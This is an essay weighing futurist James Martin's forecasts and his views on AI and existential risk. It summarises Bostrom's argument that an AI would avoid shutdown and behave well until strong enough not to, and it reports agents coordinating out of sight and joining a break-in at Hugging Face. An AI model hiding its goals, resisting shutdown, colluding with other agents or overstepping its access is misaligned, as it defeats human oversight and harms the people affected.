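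Martin's (2007) *The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century* summarised his book as 17 tasks, from reversing poverty to preventing all-out war. A revised first chapter, online by 2010, listed 16 "mega-problems", and Le Pla's short review, *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, counted 15 challenges. The links between the challenges matter more than their number. For instance, water shortages could cause famines and wars at a time when terrible weapons were becoming cheaper. Martin thought the solutions were linked too, and that most were not technically difficult. He mainly blamed bad management and a lack of foresight.

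This diagnosis suited a man who had spent decades advising companies, but it makes the problems sound easier than they are. Better management alone cannot settle a conflict of interest, and Martin described a very large one. He valued the world's oil reserves at roughly $60 trillion, and their owners would lose much of that if everyone else gave up oil quickly.

Martin believed that technology caused problems and could also solve them. He thought that only an extreme catastrophe could stop industrialisation, and that each advance increased both the good and the harm people could do. He therefore argued that people should speed up the best technologies and hold back the worst. Bostrom had recommended much the same policy in 2002, calling it "differential technological development".

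### An intelligence unlike ours

Martin's main ideas about AI predate his School. In *After the Internet* (2000), subtitled *Alien Intelligence*, he argued that computers were developing an intelligence radically different from ours and more powerful within its areas of focus, which he later called non-human-like intelligence. A blog review, *The Meaning of the 21st Century by James Martin* (2008), explains that he had in mind techniques such as pattern recognition, data mining and evolutionary programs. An evolutionary program tries a vast number of possible solutions and selects the ones that work. The selected solution may work very well even though nobody understands why.

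Martin found this worrying at first. UFO Magazine (2002) reported a series of radio interviews in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil said the danger lay in the people who controlled the technology. Martin thought the machines' power could itself be a threat, because they would be far ahead of us and we might not be able to follow the logic behind their advice. He asked whether we or the machines would be in control.

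Martin was calmer by 2010, when he told Santamaria that the technological singularity was exciting and did not scare him. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people design still more intelligent ones, and change becomes too fast for people to understand. Martin considered it inevitable, but he rejected the "doomsday view" of a sudden runaway that nobody knows how to control. He expected many separate transitions, in different fields and at different times, with people and machines working closely together.

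He also dismissed the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer as fantasy. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do, though most computer scientists reject Penrose's argument. Two years earlier, FHI had published a roadmap for brain emulation, a closely related idea. Martin was funding the institute and doesn't seem to have minded that it took the idea seriously.

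The language models that dominate AI in 2026 are less alien than Martin expected, because they learned largely from human writing and answer in ordinary language. He also wrote that machine intelligence is "very narrow but can be miles deep", but a single language model can write a program, summarise a contract and discuss a poem. He was closer to the truth about how well people would understand such machines, since researchers still cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers.

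### Rees, Bostrom and the odds of survival

Martin wrote his book partly in response to Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*, but he overstated Rees's warning. He reported Rees as giving *Homo sapiens* no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Tickell's review of Rees's book, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes Rees as giving those odds to "our present civilisation on earth". In *The Energy Challenge*, Rees (2007) described the figure as civilisation's chance of reaching 2100 "without a disastrous setback".

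People could survive many such setbacks, so Martin had turned an estimate largely about global catastrophic risk into one about extinction. The mistake was easy to make, and Bostrom (2009) also gave the figure as the odds of human survival.

Like Martin, Rees saw strong grounds for techno-optimism, the belief that new technology, well used, is the main way out of humanity's problems. His first priority was clean-energy research on the scale of the Apollo programme. Many of his colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did and regarded him as an optimist, a label he accepted. He called Martin's *The Meaning Of The 21st Century* "a privilege to read", a line that its publisher, Penguin, quoted.

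Martin was less consistent than Rees about the odds. He wrote in his book that the combined risks gave a "relatively high probability" of humanity not surviving the century. Danaylov (2012) reports in *Voices from Oxford* that Martin later told an interviewer that humanity will survive the century, and that our choice is whether the century brings disasters and near extinction. He may have meant this as encouragement, because he was still worried. In a late lecture, he said that people were "almost totally unprepared" for the changes ahead (Martin, 2013, *The Transformation of Humankind*).

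Martin disagreed with Bostrom mostly about speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats loss of control as the central danger. He argues that a machine able to improve its own design could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months. High intelligence would not give it good goals, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It might also behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, so people could not rely on testing it first.

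People could learn from early failures if Martin was right about many separate transitions, but they would have to solve the problem in advance if Bostrom was right.

Martin played down the danger of "runaway computer intelligence" in 2010 but still included it in his list of mega-problems. In his 2007 summary, he had also called for "technical controls" to make machines act in our best interests, which is close to what FHI's researchers were working on. He was funding research on a danger he thought was real, though probably less sudden than Bostrom feared.

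AI has so far advanced unevenly, as Martin expected, but people have still lost control of some systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People could at least investigate the failure afterwards, which supports Martin's hope that they would have time to learn.

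### How the forecasts turned out

Martin told Newman that he had no crystal ball and followed the facts to their logical consequences. The table compares eight of his claims with the evidence available in late 2026.

| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked computers will spread to ordinary homes | 1977 | No date | Routine in rich countries since the 2000s | Right |
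| World population will peak at about 8.9 billion | By 2010 | Mid-century | About 8.3 billion and still rising | Probably too low |
| If a lethal flu spreads, governments will quarantine people and stop flights | By 2010 | No date | Many did so for Covid-19 in 2020 | Right in substance, though Covid-19 is not flu |
| Machines will do 80% of 2010's jobs better and more cheaply | 2010 | About 2040 | Strong at software, uneven elsewhere | Not yet due |
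| Software will breed its own code | 2010 | "Soon" | AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories, usually with human help | Mostly right, but slower than "soon" suggests |
| An extra chromosome is very easy to add to a person | 2010 | Already true, he said | Experiments in cells and animals, but no treatment | Wrong |
| Tiny implants will reach brain cells through the blood | 2010 | "Soon" | One larger device in patients' veins, and tiny ones in mice | Partly right |
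| Corporations will be richer and more powerful than countries | 2010 | Within a few decades | Very large companies, still subject to national laws | Too vague to score |

The 1977 forecast comes from *The Wired Society*. Newman credits the book with predicting personal computers and the internet. Martin adds mobile phones in *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, the notice for a talk he gave at Microsoft. Neither source mentions e-commerce, so they don't support crediting him with predicting that too. Martin had worked on networked computers since about 1960. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff also described a society linked by computer conferencing, in *The Network Nation* in 1978.

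Martin's population figure should have been one of his safest forecasts, because he treated population as a trend with unstoppable momentum. He took the figure from the computer models of the day. In 2024, however, the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

His forecast about jobs still has about fourteen years to run. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But METR's tasks are largely software, and a success rate of about half is too low for most employers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks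 from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Eighty per cent by 2040 now looks possible, which few people would have said in 2010, but much of the work people did in 2010 was physical or face to face.

The forecast about software has held up better. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a process much like breeding. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

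The self-feeding process Martin predicted may have started, but people still do much of the steering. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

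Martin's medical claims were the most careless. He told Santamaria that doctors could put any genes they liked on a 24th chromosome and that the patient's children would never inherit it. But whether children inherit added genes depends on which of the patient's cells carry them, and adding extra chromosomes remains a difficult laboratory technique. Doctors have treated sickle-cell disease by editing genes in blood-forming cells, a different method that achieves Martin's aim because patients do not pass the changes on.

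Martin's forecast about implants is harder to judge. Synchron, an American company, threads a mesh of electrodes through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the brain, and paralysed patients have used it to control computers. In 2025 researchers at MIT reported attaching much smaller wireless devices to immune cells, which carried them through the blood into the brains of mice. Neither device offers the brain-to-brain communication that Martin expected.

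Martin's claim about corporations is hard to score because he did not say how to measure power. The largest technology companies have stock-market values above the annual output of most countries, but market value and annual output measure different things. Governments still tax these companies, sue them and decide what they may sell.

Obituaries and publicity notices give a more flattering record because they mostly repeat the same successes, the internet and the attack on New York in *Technology's Crucible*. Martin wrote more than 100 books and lectured for decades, so he was bound to have some striking hits. The attack was also a scenario, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. But the notices leave out the flu warning and the advice about China, which now dominates the manufacture of solar panels and exports electric cars in large numbers.

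### The reviewers' objections

Publishers Weekly called Martin's *The Meaning of the 21st Century* "just plain crazy in its zeal for emerging technologies", though also exhilarating and thought-provoking. The reviewer was struck by the promise of superhuman strength and lives of 1,000 years or more. Twenty years later, the lifespans still sound crazy, though machines that match people at skilled intellectual work no longer do. Martin also devoted much of the book to the harm that technology could cause.

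Kirkus Reviews found "off-kilter ideas", including "electronic brain appendages" that might help people think their way out of global warming. Synchron's patients, who have brain implants, show that the device was not absurd. The expected benefit is harder to defend, because a lack of clever people is not why climate policy has been slow. Martin himself blamed vested interests and short-sighted politicians, which brain implants would not change.

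Newman recalled that social scientists in the 1960s had promised an "age of leisure" by the end of the century, which never arrived. Martin's best reply would be that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move into other jobs, whereas a machine that is better than people at most jobs could take the new ones too. But leisure also depends on who receives the income the machines produce. Martin partly conceded this when he warned Newman of mass unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. In 2013, researchers on a programme his School funded gave a lower figure than his 80%, but theirs measured jobs at high risk of automation, not jobs already lost.

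The 2008 blog reviewer raised a sharper objection to Martin's view that scientists should stop any line of research that seemed likely to produce an immensely dangerous weapon, such as a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. Less scrupulous groups would continue in secret, the reviewer argued, and careful scientists would then lack the knowledge to defend against them. This is a real drawback, but restraint can make sense even if some groups ignore it, because publishing the method would help many more groups than the few able to discover it alone.

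An unsigned review of *The Meaning of the 21st Century* on a British bioethics website praises Martin's breadth but calls parts of his treatment simplistic. The reviewer objects most to a passage that suggests governments may sort the public into security categories but barely discusses how to protect the data. This objection is hard to answer. Martin could also be loose with facts. His claim that only 10% of edible fish remain in the oceans is probably a garbled version of a 2003 estimate by Ransom Myers and Boris Worm, which covered only large predatory fish.

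### Techno-utopian assumptions in the field

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related criticism of existential-risk research as a whole. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and rests on three beliefs: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in what we do now. They objected that few people hold these values, and that a small group should not define humanity's worst outcomes for everyone else.

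They criticise Bostrom and the philosophers who developed his ideas. Martin is not part of their argument, but he shared some of the outlook they describe. He thought transhumanism could lead to a far more advanced civilisation, but warned that people might lose qualities that make them human and that the technology would divide those who had it from those who did not. He also assumed that technology would keep advancing whatever anyone did.

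But Martin had no theory about adding up well-being across future generations, and he defined existential risk as a risk that could end *Homo sapiens*. Unlike Bostrom's definition, his did not require a view about what humanity ought to become. He also counted poverty, water and failing states among the century's central dangers. He wanted schools everywhere to teach young people about the choices ahead, which put him closer to Cremer and Kemp than to the researchers they criticised.
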